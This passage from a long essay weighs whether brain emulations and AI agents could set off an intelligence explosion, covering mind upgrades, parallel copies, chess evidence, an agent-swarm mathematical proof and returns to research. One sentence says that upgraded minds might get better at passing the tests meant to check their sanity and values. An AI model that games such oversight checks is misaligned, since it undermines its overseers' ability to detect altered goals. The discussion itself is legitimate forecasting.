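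A more ambitious version would add modules designed for particular kinds of problem. Sotala describes Yudkowsky's idea of a "codic cortex", which would let a mind perceive computer code as directly as the visual cortex lets us perceive objects. Someone who had one might see at a glance that two differently written programs do the same thing. Sotala thinks that improving a module for designing other modules would have a disproportionate effect, because it would help in designing every later one. This is very close to the self-amplifying capacity that Chalmers's argument depends on, but building such a module would require the kind of knowledge about minds that emulation does not supply.

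### Joining minds

The two halves of a human brain communicate through a bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres. Sotala and Valpola write that when surgeons cut this bundle, they create two conscious minds, each with its own knowledge and preferences. They argue that connecting two brains in a similar way could make one mind out of two, and estimate that this would take at least millions of connections. Implants in living people have far fewer. One described in 2006 used 96 electrodes to let a person control a robotic hand by thought, and cochlear implants for deaf people generally use 16 to 22.

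This obstacle would almost disappear for emulations. If the same computer runs both brains, connecting a neuron in one to a neuron in the other may be no different from connecting two neurons in the same brain. Large groups would not need much extra hardware either. If every pair in a group of a thousand emulations had 200 million connections, the total would be about 100 trillion, roughly the number of synapses in a single human brain.

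Sotala and Valpola use the example of an economist and a physicist to illustrate the benefit of joining minds. There may be a connection between their fields that only a person with deep knowledge of both would notice. The two could explain their subjects to each other, but they would first have to suspect that it was worth the effort. A joined mind could notice the connection easily. This would be an improvement in quality, since neither person could have had the idea alone. A joined mind also resembles Vinge's picture of a strongly superhuman mind, which he thought would probably be a society of components, some of them very competent.

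But nobody has measured any gain in intelligence from joining minds, and Sotala and Valpola acknowledge that they skip many practical details. The joined mind might not stay sane. Two people who believe they share a goal might discover, once joined, that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. People might be unwilling to expose their own or their friends' secrets. An enemy could also deliberately create a flawed mind and send it to join a group.

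Engineers could repeat the upgrade by adding more members, but each new member would probably contribute less once the group covered most fields. An emulation that merged with a new copy of itself would gain no knowledge. Sotala and Valpola think it might gain a second train of conscious thought, which a biological brain apparently cannot support.

### Building a different kind of mind

The most difficult option is to find out how the brain works and build an AI that uses its methods without copying all its details. The forum discussion calls such systems neuromorphic, and its author expects them to replace emulations almost as soon as emulations exist, because engineers could run billions of cheap experiments and employers would prefer whatever was most productive. If so, Hanson's age of em would hardly happen. A comment on *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft*, an online draft about types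 of digital intelligence, suggests that engineers could gradually replace the parts of an emulation, swapping each for a purpose-built module as soon as they understand that part.

Leaving out biological detail could save a great deal of computing power. Sotala cites estimates of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ operations per second for running an upload at human speed. Two estimates for an AI built on other principles are 10¹¹ and 10¹⁴. The lowest estimate for an upload is therefore ten thousand times the highest for such an AI, though all these figures are little more than guesses. Using less computing power would also only make it possible to run more minds or run them faster. It would not make the minds themselves better.

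Sotala also cites a production planning benchmark on which performance rose by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000, so the gain from algorithms roughly doubled every year for fifteen years. This is the clearest example of repeated improvement in the evidence about upgrades. But it measures how fast programs solved one well-defined problem, and people had written those programs and knew how they worked. The brain's methods may leave much less room for improvement or be much harder to find.

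If engineers did find them, they would have a method they could extend in Chalmers's sense. Later versions could differ from the human brain as much as was useful, and the result would no longer be an emulation of anyone.

### Code that nobody understands

Engineers could port a brain to a computer without understanding it, but Hanson thinks their ignorance would be a serious problem once they wanted to change how the mind works.

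In an email exchange about rejuvenating old emulations, Hanson (2016, *Critical take on The Age of Em*) explains why he thinks building a generic brain from examples would be hard. He asks the reader to imagine receiving dozens of decades-old financial programs that all do similar tasks. The programs are badly tangled and come only as object code, the form that a computer runs, without the more readable version that programmers wrote. Working out from them how to build a generic financial system would be very hard. He compares the human brain to these programs, calling it "spaghetti object code".

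Rafal Smigrodzki, another participant, replied that brains are a different kind of software because they are all minor variations on one theme, they consist of distinct modules, and whole scientific disciplines already describe them. He also argued that a brain organises itself from a fairly small number of principles and that most of its complexity comes from learning, so engineers would only need to know the principles. As evidence of modularity, he pointed to devices that read signals from a few hundred electrodes and move a limb, bypassing the cerebellum and spinal cord.

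Hanson answered that statistical software learns from data too, and is no easier to untangle. He wrote that nobody knows whether brains are more modular than typical software, or whether a few principles would be enough without masses of other details. Software becomes harder to change as it ages, and attempts to tidy it up have only limited success. He thought that one example about moving limbs proved very little and that Smigrodzki's conclusion sounded like wishful thinking.

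Hanson was right about the limb example, because controlling an arm is very different from reasoning. Sotala treats the general question as open. Intelligence might have a compact theory, as gravity does, or it might be a collection of special tricks that engineers would have to improve one at a time.

Hanson's analogy is also weaker than it looks, because a brain tolerates interference much better than most programs do. One wrong instruction can crash a program, but people often keep most of their abilities after a small stroke, and the experiments on rerouted vision suggest that the cortex can learn to use signals it doesn't normally receive. This tolerance has limits, and in his 1994 essay Hanson predicted that early uploads with faults in details such as the hormonal control of emotion would probably go mad. He also observed that evolution mostly left the brain's old systems alone and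 wrapped new ones around them. Engineers who didn't understand an emulated brain might do well to do the same, adding to it before trying to redesign it.

A more general reply to the objection is that experimenters can proceed by trial and error, keeping changes that work without knowing why they work. Natural selection produced the human brain with no understanding at all. Chalmers argues that brute-force emulation could come first and understanding later, once scientists can experiment easily on the emulation. Engineers already improve artificial neural networks by training them, with only a limited understanding of what happens inside. But people chose the structure of those networks because it is easy to train, whereas a scanned brain would come with no training procedure except ordinary learning.

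But trial and error may not go very far. It makes small changes and keeps those that help, so it stops when no small change is an improvement. Chalmers thinks intelligent designers could also jump to quite different designs, and that this can go much further. Such jumps seem to require understanding. Emulated brains could therefore be upgraded without being understood, but the results might be limited to minds rather like our own until neuroscience advanced enough to explain them.

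Backups make the experiments safe only in that a failure need not be permanent. Shulman expects competition to push emulations towards changes that raise productivity at some risk of insanity or altered values. Experimenters could check for these problems by staging situations and inspecting the software, but an upgraded mind might be better at passing such tests. If emulations are conscious, many of the failed copies would presumably also suffer.

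Hanson thinks the era of emulations could end when people learn enough about brains to modify minds substantially. He and the people who expect an explosion therefore disagree mainly about how long that would take and how much emulations could do in the meantime.

### Which upgrades would pass Good's test

Under Good's test, upgraded minds must design still better minds in a self-sustaining loop. Copying the most capable people at their best fails the test because it creates no mind better than those that already existed. Adjusting the brain's chemistry could produce the first mind more intelligent than any human, but the gains would end once engineers found the best settings.

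Trial and error is harder to classify. If ordinary emulations bred more intelligent copies by a routine that worked equally well whoever ran it, minds might improve steadily, as crops do under a plant breeder, but the more intelligent copies would be no better at making further improvements. Chalmers similarly treats evolution as at most an indirect case of less intelligent systems creating more intelligent ones. Trial and error would pass Good's test if the improved copies took over the experiments and chose better changes to try than their predecessors could have.

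Extra neurons, new modules and joined minds could pass in the same way if they made emulations better at improving brains and met Yudkowsky's condition that each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. Nobody has the measurements needed to say whether they would meet it. A module for designing modules looks the most promising of these but also requires the most understanding.

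A new kind of AI built on the brain's methods has the best chance of passing, because its designers could keep improving it without having to preserve a human brain. Emulations might be able to begin the loop without being more intelligent than people, and in 1959 Good required only that his "good enough" machine could begin it. Their successors would continue the loop, and after a few generations might have little in common with the people whose brains were scanned.

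## Whether thinking time and extra copies can replace a better mind

The usual argument that extra time cannot replace a better mind is Vinge's example of a dog whose mind runs faster but never reaches human insight. In the 1998 debate, Hanson and Sullivan both held that the comparison with humans fails because human thought and language are general and a dog's are not. If so, a sped-up human might, with enough time, reach insights that a sped-up dog never could.

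### What patience can do

Extra thinking time would help a person more than a dog, because a person can write down a half-finished argument, forget it, and build on it ten years later. A dog keeps only what it remembers, so it would probably be about as far along in its nine-hundredth year of thinking as in its tenth.

*The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) connects human generality with the Church–Turing thesis. Under this thesis, a person following a method can compute exactly the same functions of whole numbers as a Turing machine, an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules. A single "universal" Turing machine can imitate all the others, and so could a person with the right instructions and enough paper. If a superhuman mind is a kind of program, a person, unlike a dog, could therefore run it by hand.

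In practice this would take far too long. Suppose the superhuman mind performs only 10¹⁵ operations per second, the lowest estimate for a human brain that Hutter cites, and the person performs one. The person would need about 32 million years to work through one second of the superhuman mind's thought, and an emulation running a thousand times faster would need 32,000 calendar years. The person also might not understand the result. In Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules and never learns the language.

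The other difficulty is working memory. People can hold only about four unrelated items in mind at once. Notes help with long chains of reasoning, but someone usually has to think of several ideas together to notice that they are connected. Experts partly get around this by learning to treat a familiar group of items as one. An emulation would have plenty of time to become an expert, but it would still have a human memory and imagination.

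A rough calculation shows how far extra time and copies might make up for the lack of a better mind. Suppose a discovery depends on seeing that six of the thousand known facts in a field fit together. There are about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose six. A million emulations running a thousand times faster than a human brain, each checking one combination per subjective second, would get through them all in about 16 days. If the discovery depended on eight facts, they would need more than 700 years.

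Real researchers have a sense of which combinations are worth trying, and a mind with better judgement could skip nearly all of the search. Extra time and copies can make up for somewhat worse judgement, but the amount needed may rise very steeply as the problems get harder. Hanson and Sullivan seem right that a fast human is not in the dog's position, but it doesn't follow that a fast human could do whatever a better mind could do.

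### Other arguments about the dog

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Walsh (2016) disputed the argument that a singularity will come because silicon is much faster than brain tissue and keeps getting faster. He wrote that a faster dog is still unlikely to play chess. Human intelligence also depends on many years of experience and training, and he doubted that a higher clock speed could replace them. He expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, and doubted only that runaway growth in their intelligence would follow.

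*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) says that the possibility of brain emulation undermines this argument. It does not explain why, but presumably the reason is that an emulation starts with an adult's abilities and experience, so speed does not have to create them. This is a good answer to Walsh, who was asking whether faster computers would become as intelligent as people, but it does not answer Vinge's question about what lies above the human level. The review also cites Sotala's suggestion that powerful mental representations could quickly take an AI past human quality. Giving an emulation such representations would mean upgrading its mind, so the suggestion supports Vinge's view that speed is not enough.

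Yampolskiy instead questions whether the dog would fail. Trainers have taught animals some sign language and basic arithmetic, and better teaching over longer periods has helped people whom earlier teachers considered unteachable. He thinks a dog might play a decent game of chess after thousands of years of training. He answers the objection that dogs lack the necessary brain structures by saying that people missing most of their brain can have nearly normal abilities.

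That last point is weaker than it sounds. The patient in the report Yampolskiy cites, a French civil servant whose skull was largely full of fluid, had an IQ of 75 and had grown up among people who taught him to speak. But Yampolskiy is right that the argument remains speculation until someone tests an accurate digital dog. A dog's brain has far fewer neurons than a human's, so engineers could probably run that experiment before they could emulate a person.

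Walsh also raised a difficulty for Hanson and Sullivan, although he was not answering them. He saw no reason why the human level should be a tipping point, since Copernicus and Darwin showed that people are less special than they had believed. But only one living species accumulates technology from generation to generation, which suggests a threshold somewhere between other apes and us. This leaves open whether there is another threshold above us, and if there is, we might have no idea that it is there.

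### Hutter's three cases

Hutter's uploads would notice different things depending on whether the extra computing power goes to their whole virtual world, to the minds alone, or to additional minds.

| Use of the extra computing power | What the emulations would notice | What biological people would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up the minds and their world equally | Nothing, unless they can see outside, where everything slows down | Activity speeds up until they can no longer follow it |
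| Speed up only the minds | Their surroundings slow down, which leaves more time to think but less news to think about | Better decisions per calendar hour, perhaps up to a limit |
| Add minds at a fixed speed | More neighbours and faster progress, but nobody more intelligent | More inventions per year |

In the first case, the emulations achieve no more per subjective year than before. Hutter compares the accelerating virtual world to a black hole in reverse. An astronaut who falls into a black hole reaches the centre in a finite time by their own clock, but distant observers never see the astronaut cross the edge. If the virtual world kept speeding up without limit, its inhabitants could live through an endless future while only a finite time passed outside. They could slow down to share information with biological people, but the human brain would limit how much people could absorb.

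In the second case, extra thinking time comes closest to replacing a better mind, but the mind can run short of new information. A one-day reaction would last nearly three subjective years for a chemist running a thousand times faster than normal. The chemist could plan the next experiment very carefully but would eventually have nothing left to think about. Hutter also considers the opposite change, in which only the surroundings speed up. The mind's decisions are then better informed but less carefully reasoned.

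Emulated mathematicians could mostly work at full speed, because everything they need can run on the same computer. Emulated chemists would often have to wait for physical experiments. The same speed-up could therefore be worth much more in some fields than in others, even if all the researchers were equally able.

The third case is the only one in which the inhabitants themselves would see progress speed up, because more people are inventing things while their subjective time still matches time outside. Hutter argues that each individual's intelligence would stay bounded even if the emulations found better algorithms, because each has a fixed amount of computing power. For the same reason, he finds an intelligence explosion implausible if the whole virtual world has fixed resources.

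### A ceiling on intelligence

A better mind would also have little left to offer if people were already near the ceiling on intelligence that Hutter considers possible. To study this, he uses a formal measure that he developed with Shane Legg, which scores an agent by how well it achieves goals across all computable environments. It can be written as

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*).

Here *π* is the agent and *μ* is an environment, such as a game. *V* is the agent's expected success in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum covers all the environments, and each extra bit of *K* halves an environment's weight. No agent can score above 1. The best possible agent, called AIXI, cannot run on any real computer, so real minds can only approach its score.

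Hutter's measure of intelligence counts turns rather than seconds, because the environment waits for the agent to act. An emulation that made the same choices as the original person, only sooner, would therefore get the same score. An emulation that used its speed to think longer before each choice might get a higher one.

A maximum score may not rule out an intelligence explosion, because whether growth looks limited depends on the scale. Suppose a chess program's intelligence *I* rises steadily towards a maximum of 1. On the scale 1/(1 − *I*), scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 10, 100 and 1,000, and the same progress grows without limit. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible for chess, but notes that tiny differences near the top could still decide who wins, as split seconds do in sport.

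At noughts and crosses, a superintelligence would have no advantage over a child who had learned the perfect strategy. In any activity where people are already near the limit, fast emulations would be as good as far better minds, and they would be available sooner. Walsh sees no reason to think that human intelligence in general is close to its limit, or that it is far from it. The distance may well differ between activities. People with calculators have reached the limit in arithmetic, but nothing suggests that anyone is near one in pure mathematics.

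### Why a thousand researchers are not a thousand times better than one

Extra researchers help most when a problem requires trying a long list of possibilities and no attempt depends on another. A thousand researchers who divide up the list will then finish a thousand times sooner than one. But in most research, some steps have to wait for earlier ones, so Amdahl's law limits the benefit of extra people just as it limits the benefit of extra processors.

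People also repeat one another's work. If a thousand researchers each picked one of a thousand approaches at random, they would try only about 632 of them, because many would pick the same ones. Real researchers might do worse, since they tend to crowd into the approaches that look most promising.

They can avoid this by talking, but talking takes time. If everyone in a group of a thousand spent one hour a year exchanging ideas with each of the others, each person would spend 999 hours in conversation, about half of a normal working year. Organisations save most of this time by passing information through managers, who inevitably leave some of it out. Faster emulations would finish their conversations in less calendar time, but they would still spend the same share of their working lives on them.

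Copies of one person could explain things to each other quickly because they would share a vocabulary, training and memories. They could also divide a list of approaches among themselves with less arguing than most people over who gets the dull ones. But the list would contain only approaches that this one person could think of.

The loss from correlated errors is easiest to measure when a group averages its members' estimates. If *n* people make errors of similar size, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two people's errors, the group is as accurate as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) people whose errors are unrelated. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand people are about as accurate as ten people with unrelated errors, and so are a million. With a correlation of 0.5, no group is more accurate than two such people. Nobody knows the correlation between copies of the same person, but it would presumably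 start out very high.

Copies could become less alike if each studied a different subject for twenty subjective years, which would take about a week at a thousandfold speed-up. They would then have different knowledge, though probably not very different temperaments or talents. Employers could also copy many different people. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects them usually to copy whole teams together. That would preserve the variety within each team and its members' experience of working together, but the hundredth copy of a team would add little variety to the first ninety-nine.

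### Superorganisms

People in large organisations also waste a great deal of effort on office politics and on checking that others have done their work, because their interests conflict. Shulman thinks copies could avoid much of this by forming the kind of self-sacrificing superorganism he describes.

Such a group would start from a saved emulation whose loyalties its operators had tested thoroughly. Every copy would start with the same motives. Experience might change those motives, so each copy would agree to work for a limited time and then let a fresh copy replace it. Shulman argues that any number of copies could then cooperate without needing laws or contracts. They could also limit how many copies of an improved worker they sold, to avoid driving down its wages, and spend the profits on further research.

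Emulations might have selfish reasons to train their descendants to be less selfish than themselves. Shulman gives the example of an emulation that cares only about its own future selves. If it makes two copies and cares about both equally, it would want each copy to care as much about the other as about itself, because otherwise they might compete in ways that left both worse off.

Superorganisms that distrust each other could still enforce agreements. Shulman imagines inspection teams with members from each side, working inside a computer program that everyone can examine. The inspectors could send only short, public messages, and their operators would regularly reset them to a saved state so that they couldn't take secrets back to their own side.

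In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson separates two arguments in this proposal. The first is that evolution in general will favour superorganisms, because shared values make coordination easier and are easy to maintain. The second is that emulations in particular would have unusually few drawbacks and unusually large benefits from forming superorganisms. The second argument is more persuasive, because it relies on things that emulations could do and people can't, such as restoring a colleague to an earlier mental state.

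But a superorganism mainly solves the problem of trust. Its members would still have to wait for each other's results, and its methods for keeping them loyal would also tend to keep them alike. Deleting a copy after an hour removes whatever it learned along with any change in its values. Shulman allows for new snapshots after a copy has acquired useful information, so a superorganism could keep a library of specialists. But a specialist could change its mind about the group's aims during twenty subjective years of training. The group would have to test those specialists again or accept less variety.

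A superorganism could thus use many minds far more efficiently than a company does. But Shulman's argument does not show that the group would have ideas that humans could not, unless its experiments produced upgraded members.

### Evidence from chess

Chess gives some measurements of how far time can replace judgement. When the program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, it examined about 200 million positions a second. Kasparov can hardly have considered more than a few, so the program's speed made up for its much cruder judgement. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, a program running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with a grandmaster-level result while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second. The two programs faced very different opponents, but if the programs were about equally strong, Pocket Fritz's better judgement made up for Deep Blue's ten-thousandfold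 advantage in speed.

Doubling a chess program's thinking time typically adds about 50 to 100 points to its rating, and less once the program is very strong. A player rated 100 points above an opponent scores about 64% against them. Ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase, might therefore add 500 to 1,000 points. The upper figure is about the gap between a good club player and a world champion, which most people would call a difference in quality.

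This is good evidence that speed can replace quality in chess, but whether it carries over to human minds is less clear. A chess program uses extra time systematically, by looking further ahead, and the rules define exactly which positions are wins. A person who thinks about one move for a thousand hours will probably go over the same ideas many times. Scientists often have no reliable way to tell whether they are getting closer to a discovery.

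A game in 1999 tested the effect of numbers instead. Kasparov played over the internet against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people who had a day to vote on each move, with advice from several strong young players. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, but the game was close for much of that time. Most of the voters would have lost to him quickly on their own. The team did so well largely because its best analysts worked hard and other members listened to them, so another 50,000 average players would probably have made little difference.

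### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians had not known whether a smoothly moving fluid could reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In this much larger example, a group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

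The agents resembled a population of copied minds, since they all ran on the same model and worked in parallel, though they were not emulations. They sent 2.7 million messages, or about three per agent per hour, and produced some 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One person talking at an ordinary pace would need more than 5,000 working years to say that much. Sixty specialists working for 90 years would put in a similar amount of time, so the agents' total effort may not have been much greater than what mathematicians had already put in. This comparison is very rough, because words are a poor measure of thought.

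Mathematics also suits large groups unusually well. A computer can check a finished proof, so wrong attempts do little harm as long as one attempt succeeds. Because its agents were similar, OpenAI gave different groups different versions of the problem and encouraged them to try varied approaches.

The proof might have depended mainly on the use of 10,000 copies, on the quality of the model, or on both. The model was new, and OpenAI describes it as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. The company had been training it only since 28 August when it launched the effort on 1 September, and it switched the agents to a further trained version along the way.

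People and outside information contributed too. Nearly 100 agents had already solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff then moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution. Later, the staff used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them with the others. They had started the effort after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set that includes this one. Such a rumour is useful because it suggests that a solution is within reach.

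How much outside help the agents had is disputed. According to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the forced Euler equations with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, using an approach almost nobody else was pursuing, and had put drafts into Codex. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw the pair's work before its release, but says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. If any of the pair's ideas reached the model, they could have saved the agents a lot of searching.

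The Euler result suggests that model quality mattered a lot, since 100 agents were enough to settle a hard open question. They used about 5,000 agent-hours, compared with up to 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. These figures do not show how many extra agents would make up for a weaker model, because the problems were different and the model improved in between.

To separate the effect of numbers from that of quality, someone would have to give one fixed version of the model the same problem with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents, and then try 10,000 copies of an older model. OpenAI has reported no such comparison. Cost is one obstacle. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company put its spending in the "millions of dollars", and Live Science reports that company representatives said a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort.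 The smaller groups of the new model and the 10,000 copies of the older one could easily both fail, and the first failure would be evidence that numbers mattered, the second that quality did.

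## Whether faster research would keep speeding itself up

The speed explosion keeps accelerating because every doubling of computer speed takes the emulated engineers the same two subjective years. In the 1998 debate, Hanson argued that work of this kind usually gets harder. An engineer would probably make the easiest improvements first, and the remaining ones might get harder faster than the engineer got better. People who expect runaway growth, he wrote, often imagine an engineer redesigning itself to be 1% smarter, and assume that each further 1% is no harder to find than the last. On that assumption, the engineer's intelligence would reach infinity in a finite time.

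Hanson gave several examples of improvement that did not keep speeding itself up. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so extra years of schooling eventually add less. Factory workers improve quickly at a new task and then more slowly. Average IQ scores rose for a century without rising any faster towards the end. Computers made chip engineers far more capable for decades, but Moore's law did not speed up, because the chips also became harder to design.

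Moore's law is the most relevant of these, since faster chips help engineers design the next ones. The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam points out in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* that Intel had tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores working on better processors, yet the time per doubling stayed roughly constant. But while Intel's computers got faster, its engineers still thought at human speed, which emulation would change.

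Hanson also argued on economic grounds that faster calculation makes some kinds of production cheaper, so world output jumps once and then grows at about its old rate. He accepted that a larger economy might grow somewhat faster, but argued that this had been true for millennia and gave no reason to expect more than the historical trend. He did expect spurts of growth from easy modifications to uploads and from copying workers.

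The argument is right about most work. If a firm's accountants become twice as fast, the firm saves half its accounting costs only once. Research is different because it produces such improvements. Researchers who work twice as fast make discoveries at twice the rate, at least until the discoveries get harder.

### How much harder the work would have to get

Suppose the first doubling of computer speed takes two subjective years and each later doubling takes *f* times as much research as the one before. Because the engineers run on the computers they improve, each doubling takes *f*/2 times as much calendar time as the one before. If *f* is below 2, the intervals shrink, and an endless series of them adds up to 4/(2 − *f*) years.

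| *f* | Calendar years for the first four doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | Runaway, ending after 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | Runaway, ending after 8 years |
| 1.9 | 2, 1.9, 1.8, 1.7 | Runaway, ending after 40 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Steady exponential growth |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 | Growth slows down |

Hanson could therefore be right that the work gets harder but wrong about the runaway. To prevent a runaway, each doubling of computer speed would have to take at least twice as much research as the one before. When *f* is 1.5, the eleventh doubling takes 58 times as much research as the first, but the engineers still reach a thousandfold speed-up after about seven and a half years. When *f* is close to 2, small differences in it change the time a lot, as the jump from 8 years to 40 shows. *f* also might not stay constant.

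Hanson's single jump does appear if the engineers never move to the computers they design. If *f* is 1.5 and they stay at ten times human speed, they make six doublings in a little over four years, but the seventh takes 2.3 years, longer than biological engineers would have needed for the first. Max More's word "Surge" would describe this well.

### What economists have measured

Economists who study technology often measure returns to research by how many times a technology doubles when the total research put into it doubles. In the model above, long-run returns are 1/log₂ *f*, and a runaway requires returns above 1. Returns are about 1.7 when *f* is 1.5, 1 when *f* is 2, and 0.5 when *f* is 4.

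*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, gives the best-known figures for computer chips. It estimated that keeping Moore's law going had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Chip density doubled about 21 times over that period, so each doubling took roughly 14% more research than the one before. People usually cite this estimate as evidence that research is getting harder, which it is, but the estimate also puts *f* at about 1.14, far below 2. Emulated engineers who faced the same trend and gained speed with every doubling would reach a runaway in a little under five years.

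Yudkowsky (2013) similarly notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that Intel's research spending had grown exponentially, but more slowly than the power of its chips. He cites Shulman's observation that Intel does not employ 343 million people, as it presumably would if its staff had grown as fast as the power of its chips.

Applying the figure of 1.14 to emulations has two problems. First, it measures how many transistors fit on a chip, not how fast the chip performs one step after another, and Yudkowsky notes that this serial speed had barely improved since 2004. Denser chips could divide one emulated brain among more processors, but beyond some point they would mainly run more copies. Second, doubling the number of researchers might not double their combined output. If it raised output by only 41%, a runaway would need *f* to be below 1.41 instead of 2. The estimate for chips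 would still be below that threshold, but by a smaller margin.

The other problem is that nobody knows whether the trend would last. Yudkowsky describes asking the futurist Ray Kurzweil why his chart extended Moore's law unchanged to the point where a cheap computer had a billion times the power of a brain. Kurzweil seemed to suggest that chips might get harder to improve as fast as machines got better at improving them. Yudkowsky replies that this would be an odd coincidence, because although difficulty may rise sharply at some point, there is no reason for it to do so just when computers take over the research.

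Hanson distrusts this kind of reasoning because nobody can observe "difficulty" directly. He prefers to rely on patterns that people have measured, such as his growth modes. Yudkowsky answers by drawing on the economist Robert Lucas, who showed that an observed pattern can fail when its causes change. Inflation and unemployment had moved in opposite directions while the US central bank was restraining inflation. When the bank stopped, people came to expect higher prices and the pattern shifted. This problem affects both sides, because Moore's law and the estimate of 1.14 could both fail in the same way once researchers speed up.

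The growth of science as a whole is even harder to interpret. Yudkowsky doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, despite the far larger number of scientists, though he admits that he doesn't know most fields closely. Perhaps the problems got harder, in which case they would be just as hard for emulations. Or perhaps extra scientists add little because they duplicate work and compete for attention. Speeding up each researcher would avoid much of that trouble, because more research would get done without adding researchers. Yudkowsky leans towards the second explanation. We can't tell from the historical record which is right, because no scientist has ever thought ten times faster.

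Naam offers a calculation in which improvement slows toward a limit. He assumes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, and that an AI is twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it. Its successor would be about 40% more intelligent, the next only 19% more, and intelligence would level off at twice that of the first AI.

These figures hold only if every generation starts from scratch and gets the same amount of time. If each generation built on its predecessors' work, there would be no ceiling, but *f* would be 4, so each doubling of intelligence would take twice as long as the last. Naam would still be right that there is no takeoff, but he took the square from the fastest approximate methods for simulating molecules, and nobody has shown that designing minds, or faster computers, gets harder at that rate.

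### Waiting for experiments and factories

Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor to show that the pace of a self-sustaining process depends on its delays as well as its returns. In that reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more. About 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, so the reaction took two minutes to double and Fermi could control it. If the neutrons that emerged immediately had multiplied by the same factor on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky suggests that building new instruments might slow an intelligence explosion in the same way.

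Suppose a tenth of research time now goes to experiments or manufacturing that nobody can speed up. By Amdahl's law, a thousandfold speed-up in thinking would then make the whole project only 9.9 times faster, and no speed-up in thinking could make it more than ten times faster.

In the doubling model, the first two-year doubling would include about ten weeks of waiting. If *f* is 1 and the wait never changes, the time per doubling shrinks until it levels off at about ten weeks. Speed never becomes infinite, but computers still get 32 times faster every year.

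If *f* is 1.5 and the waiting grows along with the rest of the work, progress speeds up modestly for a while instead of running away, even though waiting takes up only a tenth of the work at the start. The fourth doubling is the quickest, at about 17 months, and the seventh takes 2.6 years. After ten years, computers are about 64 times faster, compared with 32 times if they had kept doubling every two years.

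But the share of time spent waiting could also fall. Yudkowsky argues that people have had little reason to build faster instruments while their own thinking was the main limit, and that researchers would invest in better ones if instruments held them up. As evidence that most fields are short of thinking time, he points out that most laboratories close at night, whereas telescopes and particle accelerators have every minute booked. That evidence supports only a small speed-up. A laboratory open for eight hours a day could do three times as much work by never closing, but after that its fast researchers would have to wait for equipment.

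Yudkowsky also answers that fast researchers would use their waiting time well. He pictures a civilisation in a locked box with slow internet access, extracting every possible inference from the data it has. At a millionfold speed-up, a three-day delivery of custom proteins would take about 8,000 subjective years, so the civilisation would look very hard for a faster method.

He thought that if an AI could predict protein structures by thought alone, molecular nanotechnology might follow "very soon thereafter". Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction problem for single proteins in 2020, and no such nanotechnology has followed. This doesn't refute him, since he imagined a far more capable AI that would go on to design the molecular machines. But in this case, removing one obstacle to fast progress left others in place.

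Yudkowsky also expected an AI to get quicker returns from rewriting its software or spreading onto existing computers than from waiting for a new chip factory.

### Better software on the same computers

Emulations could also speed themselves up without new chips, by writing a program that reproduces the same brain with fewer operations. Very little of this work would have to wait for anything outside the computers. Existing computers could run the new program as soon as it was ready, and testing it would mostly mean running emulations on it and comparing them with earlier versions, so the tests would get faster as the emulations did.

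The loop would end when the program could not be made any more efficient. Suppose the first emulations need 10¹⁸ operations per second, the lowest of the estimates Sotala cites, and the most efficient possible program needs 10¹⁵. Engineers could then make emulations a thousand times faster, which is about ten doublings. If the first emulations need 10²² operations per second, there is room for about 23 doublings. Chips might keep improving for longer, but factories would need time to produce each new generation. A runaway driven by software would therefore be faster than one driven by chips, and probably shorter.

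Eth and Davidson (2025) make a similar argument about AI in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* They argue that AI systems able to do all the work of AI research could improve one another in a runaway loop without additional chips. They note that sceptics often overlook this possibility by concentrating on whether AI could build better hardware fast enough. They also cite evidence on how quickly research has improved AI algorithms, which suggests that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns (in the terms used here, returns might be above 1).

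Eth and Davidson examine two bottlenecks. Training an AI from scratch takes months, and improving algorithms often requires experiments that use a lot of computing power. They think researchers could get around both, because better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient in the past and might keep making them faster as the research advances.

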